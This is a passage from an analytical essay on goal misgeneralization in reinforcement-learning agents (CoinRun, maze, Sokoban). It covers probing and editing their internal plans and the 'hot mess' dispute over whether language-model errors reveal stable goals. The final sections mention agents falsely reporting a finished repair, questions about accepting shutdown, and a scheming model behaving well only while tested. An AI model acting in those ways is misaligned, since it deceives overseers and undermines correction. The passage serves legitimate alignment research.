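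Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin. This would fit an agent that wanted the coin and had a false belief about where to find it. But in training, the episode ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall. Its network could be uncertain simply because the agent had little experience of standing there with the game still running.

The researchers then trained two controllers on the test levels to determine when to request help. One received the game's images and requested help 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. The other received only the activations in the penultimate layer of the first agent's network. It requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal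 state does not represent the coin at all.

The evidence is indirect. The controller may have used ledges because they were an easier cue, and it performed very well with them. Earlier layers of the network might register the coin even if the penultimate layer does not. If Trinh and colleagues are right, though, the agent cannot take the coin into account, so it does not prefer the right-hand end to the coin. Whether it is capable of pursuing the intended goal would then depend on how quickly tuning could teach it to perceive coins.

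### Reaching the right end or just moving right

The agents may have the goal of reaching the right-hand end, or only a habit of moving right. Their success on new levels rules out a memorized sequence of moves, but it could still come from a set of habitual responses, such as jumping at gaps, avoiding enemies and otherwise going right. Telling a goal from a habit would require changing the level so that the two lead to different behaviour.

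Langosco and colleagues made one such change by letting the agent pass through the end wall. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This is evidence that reaching the wall was not its goal. But an agent might keep going because it has a habit of moving right, because it aims to get as far right as possible, or because it still expects to find a coin there.

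The agent's high value estimates at the wall at the end of the level are no evidence that it is trying to get there. Its network has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward, and training uses the critic's predictions to judge the actor's choices. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it, yet the actor continued into places that the critic rated lower. Unlike KataGo's search, the actor does not use value estimates to choose actions after training.

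A level that requires a detour to the left would better test whether an agent aims to reach the right-hand end or only has a habit of moving right. Suppose a high barrier blocks the way right, and the only ladder over it is some distance back to the left. An agent with the aim should turn back to the ladder if it can plan a route, while one with only the habit would keep pushing against the barrier. An ordinary obstacle would be less informative, because either kind of agent could jump over it. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues report a test that requires such a detour.

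If an agent's training levels never required it to turn back, it might fail to take the detour because it lacks the skill rather than the goal. Researchers could avoid this problem by training agents on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end but the route sometimes doubles back. They could then remove the coin and see whether the agents still took unfamiliar detours to the end.

The keys-and-chests agent is a better candidate for having a goal than the CoinRun agent, because it cannot find keys by always moving in one direction and may have to move away from a key at first to reach it. The same is true of agents trained to find cheese in mazes, whose networks researchers have examined directly.

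### Skilled in one test and stuck in another

Moving the coin leaves the CoinRun agents' skills usable, because platforms and enemies look as they did in training and jumping has the same effect. Since an agent can still perceive and act competently, where it goes is evidence of what it aims at, if it aims at anything. Adversarial policies tend to find situations in which perception or skill breaks down, so an agent could remain skilful when someone moves the coin and still collapse under attack. The CoinRun agents' ability to keep steering in situations unlike their training therefore does not refute the argument from collapse.

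Shah and colleagues describe an agent that showed both kinds of failure, though they did not use an adversarial search to find them. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. In training, a partner often showed it the right order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that used the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past obstacles, collecting repeated penalties and doing far worse than a random agent. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck cannot show that the agent lacked whatever led it to follow its partner in the other test.

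Shah and colleagues describe the agent's misgeneralized goal as imitating its partner. A mistaken belief could also explain the behaviour, since an agent that aimed to visit the spheres in the right order would follow a partner it trusted to know that order. The agent observed its past rewards, so the penalties could have corrected this belief. But its partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent had no chance to learn to distrust it.

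The argument's second premise is that victims under attack do not keep steering towards any outcome. CoinRun also shows that a low score is not enough evidence for this, because an agent that misses the coin and runs skilfully to the end scores zero, just like one that dies at the first obstacle. Watching the robots' matches supports the premise better than their scores do, because it is hard to name anything that the falling runner is skilfully pursuing.

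Agents can lose their skills after an ordinary change to the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents failed on simplified versions of games they had learned. Agents that worked with objects instead of raw pixels coped well with changes of colour but failed after most changes to the gameplay. The paper concludes that such agents often succeed through spurious correlations or shallow heuristics. Skilled misgeneralization may therefore be less common than the well-known examples suggest. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, so those examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

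### Training on the exceptions

The 2% figure comes from CoinRun alone. To study how much variety training needs in general, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a mouse that earns reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Let α be the share of training levels in which going to the corner is the wrong choice, and let the best possible return in any level be 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most α on average. If training only gets within some margin ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce this mouse. For example, if α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the mouse loses at most 0.01 on average by ignoring the cheese, which is within the margin.

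Their remedy is to train on levels where the agent does worst relative to what is possible. They measure this by regret,

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose greatest regret is as small as possible. In practice, an adversary keeps choosing high-regret levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves it away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum gets within ε of the best possible average return on any mixture of the available levels, provided the agent can observe the whole level.

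The researchers tested this in three grid games. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents misgeneralized in the cheese-in-the-corner game and in a version of keys-and-chests unless at least about 10% of training levels separated the intended goal from the substitute. In a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner game. The most advanced method, which edited levels to make new ones and used the best possible return in each, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

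That method used a separate algorithm, which designers would not usually have, to calculate the best possible return. When the adversary instead estimated that return from the highest one achieved so far in a level, the method did worse than ordinary training in keys-and-chests. The estimates were unreliable because agents seldom earned a high return by chance in levels with few chests. If no training level separated the two goals, the adversary could help only if its edits could create one that did. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels that separate the goals.

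Like the theorems on self-play, the theorem on minimax regret assumes that training comes close to the ideal policy, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that their methods did not always achieve this. Regret also does not distinguish the two kinds of failure, because a mouse that bumps into walls can have as much regret as one that runs skilfully to the wrong corner. Lower regret shows that the agent does what its designers want in more situations, but not that it has acquired a stable goal.

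### Choices between unfamiliar objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict which substitute goals agents will learn. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes, then trained most of them on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had shapes or colours that no agent had met in training, and the training reward did not determine how an agent should choose between two objects.

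If these choices were arbitrary, an agent's behaviour with some pairs would reveal little about its behaviour with others. Brown and Young gave every object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

An object whose score is one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of pairs, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, compared with about half for guessing.

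The preferences also depended on training in regular ways. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Brown and Young built a simple model of how training changes the value of each feature. It used the same 57 parameters for all the agents in a larger set of 298. After they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it could predict the preferences of agents with two.

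These results are evidence that agents don't extrapolate arbitrarily off-distribution, at least where they can still navigate. They are weaker evidence that agents have goals, because a network that moves towards whatever most resembles its training object would also choose consistently. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and used the same algorithm and type of network for all of them. They suspect that the preference for shape comes from the type of network, so agents with a different type might choose differently after the same training.

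## What has been found inside maze and Sokoban agents

From the outside, a CoinRun agent that aims to reach the right-hand end looks much like one with a habit of moving right. Researchers studying maze and Sokoban agents looked for activations that seem to represent an outcome, changed them, and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. Wang and colleagues compared activations inside KataGo's network but did not alter them.

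### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and in training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes, ignored it and headed for the top right corner in others, and reached neither in still others.

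The researchers collected about 5,200 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the top right corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was a short walk from the fork, close to the fork in a straight line, or close to the top right corner.

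Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. But an agent with unchanging preferences could also choose differently in different mazes. Suppose it values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 6, and each step of delay reduces a value by 5%. If both are ten steps from the fork, the cheese is worth about 6.0 and the corner about 3.6, so the agent goes to the cheese. If the cheese is 25 steps away and the corner is still ten, the cheese is worth only about 2.8, so the agent goes to the corner.

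Two findings count against this simple account. Such an agent would consider how far the corner was from the fork, but that distance alone predicted the actual agent's choices no better than always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese also seemed to matter when the walking distance was the same, although only the walking distance affects how soon the agent arrives. Mini and colleagues infer that nearby cheese triggers the agent to pursue it, much as shard theory would predict.

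Neither finding is decisive. A distance that predicts nothing on its own may still matter in combination with others, and leaving straight-line distance out of the model lowered its accuracy only to 81.7%. When the researchers fitted the model to 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the effect of straight-line distance disappeared in three and reversed in one.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

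The maze network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose high values moved with it.

To test whether the agent uses this information, they replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. If the channels matter only because they register where the cheese is, the replacement should affect the agent only when the other maze has its cheese in a different place, and the agent should then act as if its own cheese had moved there. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and 11% when they matched. So the channels influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

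A second test gave a less clear result. Averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes, the replacements changed the agent's action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese location was random and 0.88% when it was the same. Mini and colleagues call this result somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. The averages may be small partly because the agent has little real choice at most squares in a maze.

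### Redirecting the agent with one number

The researchers then tried to send the agent to places they chose. They set a single activation in one of the 11 channels to a high value, at the grid position matching the intended destination. This changed only one number out of 32,768, but the agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

They measured the effect with

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

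where s₀ to sₜ₋₁ are the squares on the direct path to the destination, before the destination itself, and a₀ to aₜ₋₁ are the t moves along it. P is an average probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, it averaged 0.647 over all possible destinations when the researchers edited one channel, and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are not rates of arrival. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without any deviation only about 1.3% of the time, although it might still arrive after a wrong turn.

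Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find. The edits made the agent more likely to reach squares at every distance from its usual route to the top-right corner. But they worked less well on distant squares, and the agent often went towards the corner anyway.

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal, but they could equally be described as representing a belief about where the cheese is. Editing them would then deceive the agent about the cheese, much as doctored images deceived the Atari players, without changing its goal. Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. This usually had the same effect as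 hiding the cheese. The difference calculated in one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. An edit that weakened the agent's desire for cheese should not depend so closely on where the cheese was.

Still, a false belief about where the cheese is can redirect an agent only if the cheese's location helps determine where the agent goes. The edits therefore show, more firmly than watching the agent could, that it steers by the cheese in many mazes.

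The agent's attraction to the corner seems partly separate from its attraction to the cheese. Mini and colleagues calculated a similar difference in activations between a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the same maze without one. Adding this difference drew the agent further into the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. Adding it while subtracting the cheese difference made the agent ignore the cheese and go further towards the corner.

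### Reading planned moves in Sokoban

Mini and colleagues did not work out how the agent turns a location into a route. Research on Sokoban has gone further. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a level unsolvable.

The agents in these studies use a DRC, a type of recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its three layers run three times before each move and keep their activations from one move to the next. It has no built-in search procedure or model of the game, so any planning it does, unlike KataGo's hand-written search, must have come from training.

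Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. For each square of the grid, one of their probes takes the 32 activations g at that square in one layer and calculates

lₖ = wₖ · g

for each of five answers k: the next push of a box off this square will be up, down, left or right, or there will never be one. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Another probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The researchers trained the probes on records of what the agent went on to do. To check that the probes weren't working out the solutions themselves, they trained others on the picture of the board alone, and these did much worse.

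The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

### Changing the planned route

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so both teams also edited the activations. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes and 200 where it could push a box to its target, each with a short and a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long route.

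An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long way. Edits to the network's last layer succeeded 98.8% of the time for walking paths and 80.6% for box routes. Edits using vectors of similar size from untrained probes succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. The edits specified only the first square of the long way, so the agent had to find the rest itself. When an edit succeeded, the agent still put every box on a target, as one would expect if the routes were means to that outcome.

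Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single pushes in difficult levels and succeeded in 49.3% of cases on average. Edits often failed when the new push would have stranded the box, for example against a wall it had to leave to reach its target. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a case as a success if they could change the push to any of the three alternative directions without stranding the box. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually made a better plan and followed it.

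Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation than steering towards a goal for why an agent resists harmful changes to its plan and repairs the damage. They edited the activations at only one square, so the activations at other squares still held parts of the old plan and may have overridden the edit.

### How the network extends a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, found that its plans can be read without probes. Certain channels stand for a direction, and a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered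 it by 41.3%, so the difference does not come only from the number of channels.

The network's weights show how it builds a route. Suppose a box has to go three squares right to a target. The network first raises the "right" channel next to the box and next to the target. Its weights then copy high values to neighbouring squares, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two pieces meet. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so that another can form. Where routes conflict, stronger activations suppress weaker ones. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

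Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues think it resembles a search from both ends at once, because the agent drops routes that turn out to be blocked and reassigns boxes when two are headed for the same target. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate value estimate for each rival plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. Nobody has shown that this network searches by an explicit criterion, which a mesa-objective would require.

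The mechanism also blurs the distinction between the imagined planner and the habitual runner. Each weight that extends a route is a local association, like those that made up the habitual runner. Together, these associations form routes from boxes to targets in arrangements the agent has never seen.

### More time before the first move

The clearest evidence about failure comes from 200 levels that Bush and colleagues built to trap a short-sighted agent. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target looks like progress, but it seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent failed all 200 levels. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps before its first move, which gave its network longer to run, it solved the vast majority.

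In several long corridors, the researchers read the agent's planned path while it waited. At the point where it would normally have moved, it was about to make the fatal push. As the network kept running, the path grew backwards from the box at the far end. When the path reached the entrance, the agent's plan changed to pushing the first box out of the way. Someone who saw only the failures might conclude that the agent had a habit of pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target.

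Until the moment of the normal first move, an agent that waits has received the same input as one that acts, so the unfinished plan read at that point is also the plan behind the mistake. The researchers could also get the agent to solve some of these levels without waiting, by adding the missing step to its activations. The argument from collapse overlooks this kind of case, in which an agent whose steering came from training makes a move that ruins the level before its network has worked out the consequences for the second box.

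Extra time helps less in ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six steps of waiting raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, and that waiting more than 16 steps began to lower it slightly. They also found that the agent sometimes gains time early in a level by walking in a circle without touching a box, which reduces its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it began these circles and improved faster than usual during them. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early circles. Behaviour that looks aimless can therefore help an agent finish its task, though some of the circles were probably accidental. The agent also circles uselessly until time runs out after it has made a level unsolvable.

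### Plans in unusual and larger levels

Bush and colleagues also read the agent's plans in levels unlike those in training. It planned routes for five or six boxes instead of four, and when a new wall blocked a planned route, it found another. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it changed its plan in three of the five examples they show. It also planned routes from boxes to targets in levels with no agent to push the boxes, though in some of these levels the plan later vanished for no known reason. These are illustrations from hand-made levels, so they don't show how often each result occurs.

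Larger levels defeat the agent more often. The last part of the network only accepts boards of the original size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read off the next move. The modified agent then attempted levels from collections made for human players:

| Size of level | Solved | Attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training size | 221 | 486 |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 | 203 |
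| Larger in both dimensions | 64 | 484 |

The agent failed more than half of the levels that were no larger than those in training, so level size cannot be the only problem. Many of these puzzles are also hard for people. The replacement probes sometimes produced a different move from the original network.

Another test used zigzag corridors that were long but required little ingenuity. The agent solved them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it waited. In the larger ones, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but could not find the rest of the route. The 2024 paper describes the agent's moves but not its internal plan, so we can't tell whether the planned route weakened with distance or took a wrong turn.

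In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level. The change helped the network hold a long route together but did not give it a new goal. So at least on that level, the agent had lacked the planning range it needed. If it fails on other large levels for the same reason, those failures also come from a lack of skill.

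The agent seems to fail differently in a level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe in 2024, where it tries indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target. It still steers boxes towards a target, but it makes no progress towards filling all the targets. Bush and colleagues saw the agent resolve such conflicts in other levels. The network may be better described as linking each box to some target, with imperfect coordination between the boxes, than as pursuing a solved puzzle.

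### Representing a target and having a stable goal

Here, an agent represents a target if its activations indicate where something is or how to reach it and this information guides its behaviour. The editing experiments show that both agents do this. For a goal to be stable, the same outcome must also keep guiding the agent in other situations. An edit that works in 200 mazes shows only that the target guides the agent in mazes of that kind.

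The maze agent seems to combine at least two influences, the cheese and the corner, so it does not fit a simple division between agents with one stable goal and agents with none. It registers the cheese and acts on that information, so describing it as only a set of habits is inaccurate. But assuming that it wants cheese wrongly predicts more than a quarter of its choices at the fork, and it is still drawn to the corner in mazes without cheese. The experiments do not establish whether these influences are separate motives that different surroundings activate or parts of one fixed trade-off.

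The Sokoban agent is a better candidate for having a stable goal. It keeps connecting boxes to targets when researchers add walls or boxes, and some of its failures disappear when it gets more time or stronger planning weights. But neither its training nor the tests made it choose between putting boxes on targets and some other outcome that had always accompanied this in training. The maze researchers created such a choice by moving the cheese. Without a similar test, the Sokoban agent's plans are clearer evidence of how it pursues an outcome than of which outcome it would pursue if it had to choose.

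None of these papers describes training an adversary to make the agent fail while researchers read the agent's plan. The corridor levels come closest, but people designed them to exploit a weakness they already suspected. An adversary that arranged walls and boxes might find other kinds of failure, as the Go adversaries did. If the agent blundered while its network still held routes from boxes to targets, the failure would lie in the route or in the choice of the next move. If the routes disappeared or no longer led to targets, the attack would have disrupted what steers the agent toward the targets. That disruption could be in the agent's perception of the level or in what it was trying to do. Restoring the plan by editing the activations, then seeing whether the agent recovered, would help to show which.

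## Language-model agents: scattered errors or persistent aims

A large language model is a network that developers first train to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of human text. They then train it with reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning, then an answer or a command for a computer to run, and the computer's output becomes part of the text the model reads before its next step. When an attempt succeeds, for example by producing a program that passes its tests, training makes the tokens that led to the success more likely. In the notation for game agents, the situation s is all the text so far and the action a is the next token, so an agent may take many thousands of actions before it receives any reward.

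Language-model agents can fail in ways as puzzling as the robots' falls. An agent asked to repair a program might edit the wrong files and then report that it has finished. It may have been aiming at something other than the repair, or it may have had no consistent aim. Because models choose tokens partly at random, researchers can run the same task many times and see whether an agent repeats one mistake or makes a different one each time. Scattered mistakes seem to suggest that the agent has no stable goal.

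### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at Google, proposed in a blog post that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. Arguments about AI risk commonly assume the opposite, that a superintelligent machine would pursue a single goal far more consistently than any human. Sohl-Dickstein observed that when language models do something unexpected, they are almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions, and that a small change to the prompt or the random seed can change what they do.

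He tested the idea by asking 14 researchers he knew to help with a survey. Some of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, roughly how well a single consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. Among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent.

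Sohl-Dickstein presented this as a pilot experiment. The judges disagreed widely about coherence, and he noted that people may find the aims of clever creatures harder to understand, in which case a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* praises the survey but finds the arguments too weak to give his conclusions much support.

The survey's idea of coherence also differs from having a stable goal. Sohl-Dickstein put a thermostat among the most coherent things. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reader objected that responding to a stimulus looks like coherent pursuit of a goal only in a narrow set of contexts. For example, the habitual runner imagined earlier would have seemed coherent as long as the finish line stayed in the same place.

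### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the rankings with a measurement. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, had language models attempt each task at least 30 times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much the individual attempts differ from that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance,

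incoherence = variance / error

which is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and close to 1 if it has hardly any consistent mistake.

For programming tasks, the researchers counted each test of the finished program as 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose three agents attempt the same repair many times, and two tests check the result:

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
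|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the first test, never the second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test in half its attempts | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test in nine attempts out of ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The first two agents fail equally often, but only the first always fails in the same way. The third is the most reliable and also the most incoherent. If an agent sometimes fails a single pass-or-fail test and passes it with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Its incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is therefore p, the same as its pass rate.

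### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which learned to reason at length before answering. They used multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers hard science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also used SWE-bench, where agents fix real software problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

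Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence was higher on questions a model reasoned about for longer. It also rose with the number of actions an agent took on SWE-bench. In their plain-language summary, they call the prevalence of scattered errors on long tasks their most robust finding. One commenter thought it trivial because harder tasks naturally cause more mistakes, but more mistakes do not by themselves mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. In the table, the agent that fails half the time is less incoherent than the one that fails a tenth of the time.

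Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty rather than length might explain the trend. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, but the longer ones were considerably more incoherent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. A few lines of plausible reasoning may support one answer to a question, while three others look right only after a long argument. Longer attempts would then reach more varied answers, whoever was reasoning. When the researchers allowed models to reason more, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length itself is not the cause. A long chain of reasoning may instead be a sign that an attempt has run into trouble.

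Making a model larger did not reliably make its errors more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all the MMLU questions. On the easy questions their incoherence also fell, meaning that a larger share of the remaining errors were consistent. On the hardest questions incoherence tended to rise, though the trend was noisy. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that in another family, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. He thought the paper's abstract gave too much weight to the exceptions.

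Averaging several answers reduces incoherence. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world can seldom do this, because it cannot undo its first attempt and try again.

### Networks that imitate an optimizer

Exam questions have right answers, but answering them doesn't involve steering towards an outcome over many steps. Hägele and colleagues therefore also built an artificial task with a known objective. A hand-written optimizer moved a point, step by step, towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

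f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the bottom of the bowl and the matrix A makes its sides much steeper in some directions than in others. The researchers recorded 20,000 of these descents, each 4,096 steps long, and trained transformers of different sizes to predict the optimizer's next step from the point's position. They then let each network follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps from new starting points.

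Here bias is the distance from b to the network's average end point, and variance is the spread of those end points. Larger networks improved on both, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks learned the correct objective before they learned to carry out a long, coherent sequence of actions.

RobertM objects that the small networks missed the bottom from lack of ability, not from an inclination to go somewhere else. A reduction in their bias therefore doesn't show that they replaced a wrong goal with the right one. One of the paper's authors replied that a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a particular way. That is true of behaviour, but the reply doesn't distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure, and anyone asking about goals needs that distinction.

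It is also hard to credit the networks with an objective because they were trained only to copy steps and were never rewarded for reaching b. The same doubt applies to KataGo's policy output, which learned to copy the search. The variance in the networks' end points is unusual because it came from different starting points rather than from chance, since the networks always chose their most probable token.

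Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model producing text is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next according to some rule, and systems that optimize a fixed objective are vanishingly rare among all possible dynamical systems. RobertM replied with an argument he got from Claude Opus 4.5, that systems producing grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them because it does not pick systems at random. One of the paper's authors agreed and said the point was that developers have to work hard for every useful property, including optimizing a fixed objective. As in the dispute over counting arguments, the rarity of a property among all possible systems is a poor guide to what training will produce.

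### Fixed aims with unreliable skill

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that do not correspond to any stable goal. But scattered results can come from a fixed aim and unreliable skill. An archer may aim at the same target every time while the wind and a trembling hand push each arrow in a different direction. The average shot is then near the centre, and almost all the error is variance.

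RobertM makes a similar point with a model whose variance is a thousandth and whose bias is a millionth. The model would be almost entirely incoherent by the paper's definition, but he asks why that should reassure anyone that it won't coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. The author replied that this would still be a much better position, because a model that strayed towards an untrained goal would not stray towards the same one in every run. That reply fits a model that adopts different goals on different occasions, but it doesn't fit the archer. The measurement cannot distinguish the two cases because it records only outcomes, not the goals behind them.

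Errors can also be consistent without a wrong goal behind them. RobertM's example, which the author accepted, is a broken model that always gives the same answer. The game agents are better examples. If each match counts as a single pass-or-fail test, the robot runner's incoherence against its attacker is 0.14, its share of wins, and KataGo's at 4,096 visits is 0.027. The Sokoban agent failed all 200 corridor levels, so its incoherence there is 0, although it solved most of them when it had more time to compute. This measure counts both a fixed blind spot and a fixed wrong goal as bias, so by it all three agents failed as systematically as the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin.

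Hägele and colleagues' results are hard to apply to collapse under attack, because training an adversary against a frozen victim selects for consistent failures, which ordinary benchmarks don't do. A model could make scattered errors on SWE-bench and still have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in nearly every attempt.

Another commenter noted that variation can be a sign of skill. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time, so a skilled player deliberately varies their moves from game to game. The measure would count this as incoherence if the researchers' target were a particular move, but not if they measured how well the player did over many games.

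These experiments would not reveal some goals. Researchers need to know the correct result in advance to calculate bias, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about open-ended or hidden goals. The author argued that a scheming model would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. RobertM countered that such a model would behave well while it was being measured, so the data would show only its ordinary mistakes. He is right about a model that can recognize a test, and the paper's benchmarks were not designed to detect such a model.

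One defender of the paper argued that a highly capable system with a wrong goal would know how to pursue it and would therefore fail consistently, so scattered failures would be some evidence against such systems. The defender called this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. That seems fair, because the argument applies only if the system is skilled at the task where it fails, and these failures came from tasks at the edge of the models' ability.

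The authors accepted part of the criticism. One of them replied that "coherence" had caused confusion and that the paper had studied something narrower, "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised version uses the term "error-incoherence". The same author added that the paper had not studied another kind of consistency, whether the errors within a single attempt are related. An agent might steadily pursue one mistaken aim in Monday's run and a different one in Tuesday's, so it would look scattered across runs although it had a persistent aim in each. *From drift to hot mess failures* also attributes much of the disagreement to the several meanings of "coherence".

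### Goal-directedness and drift

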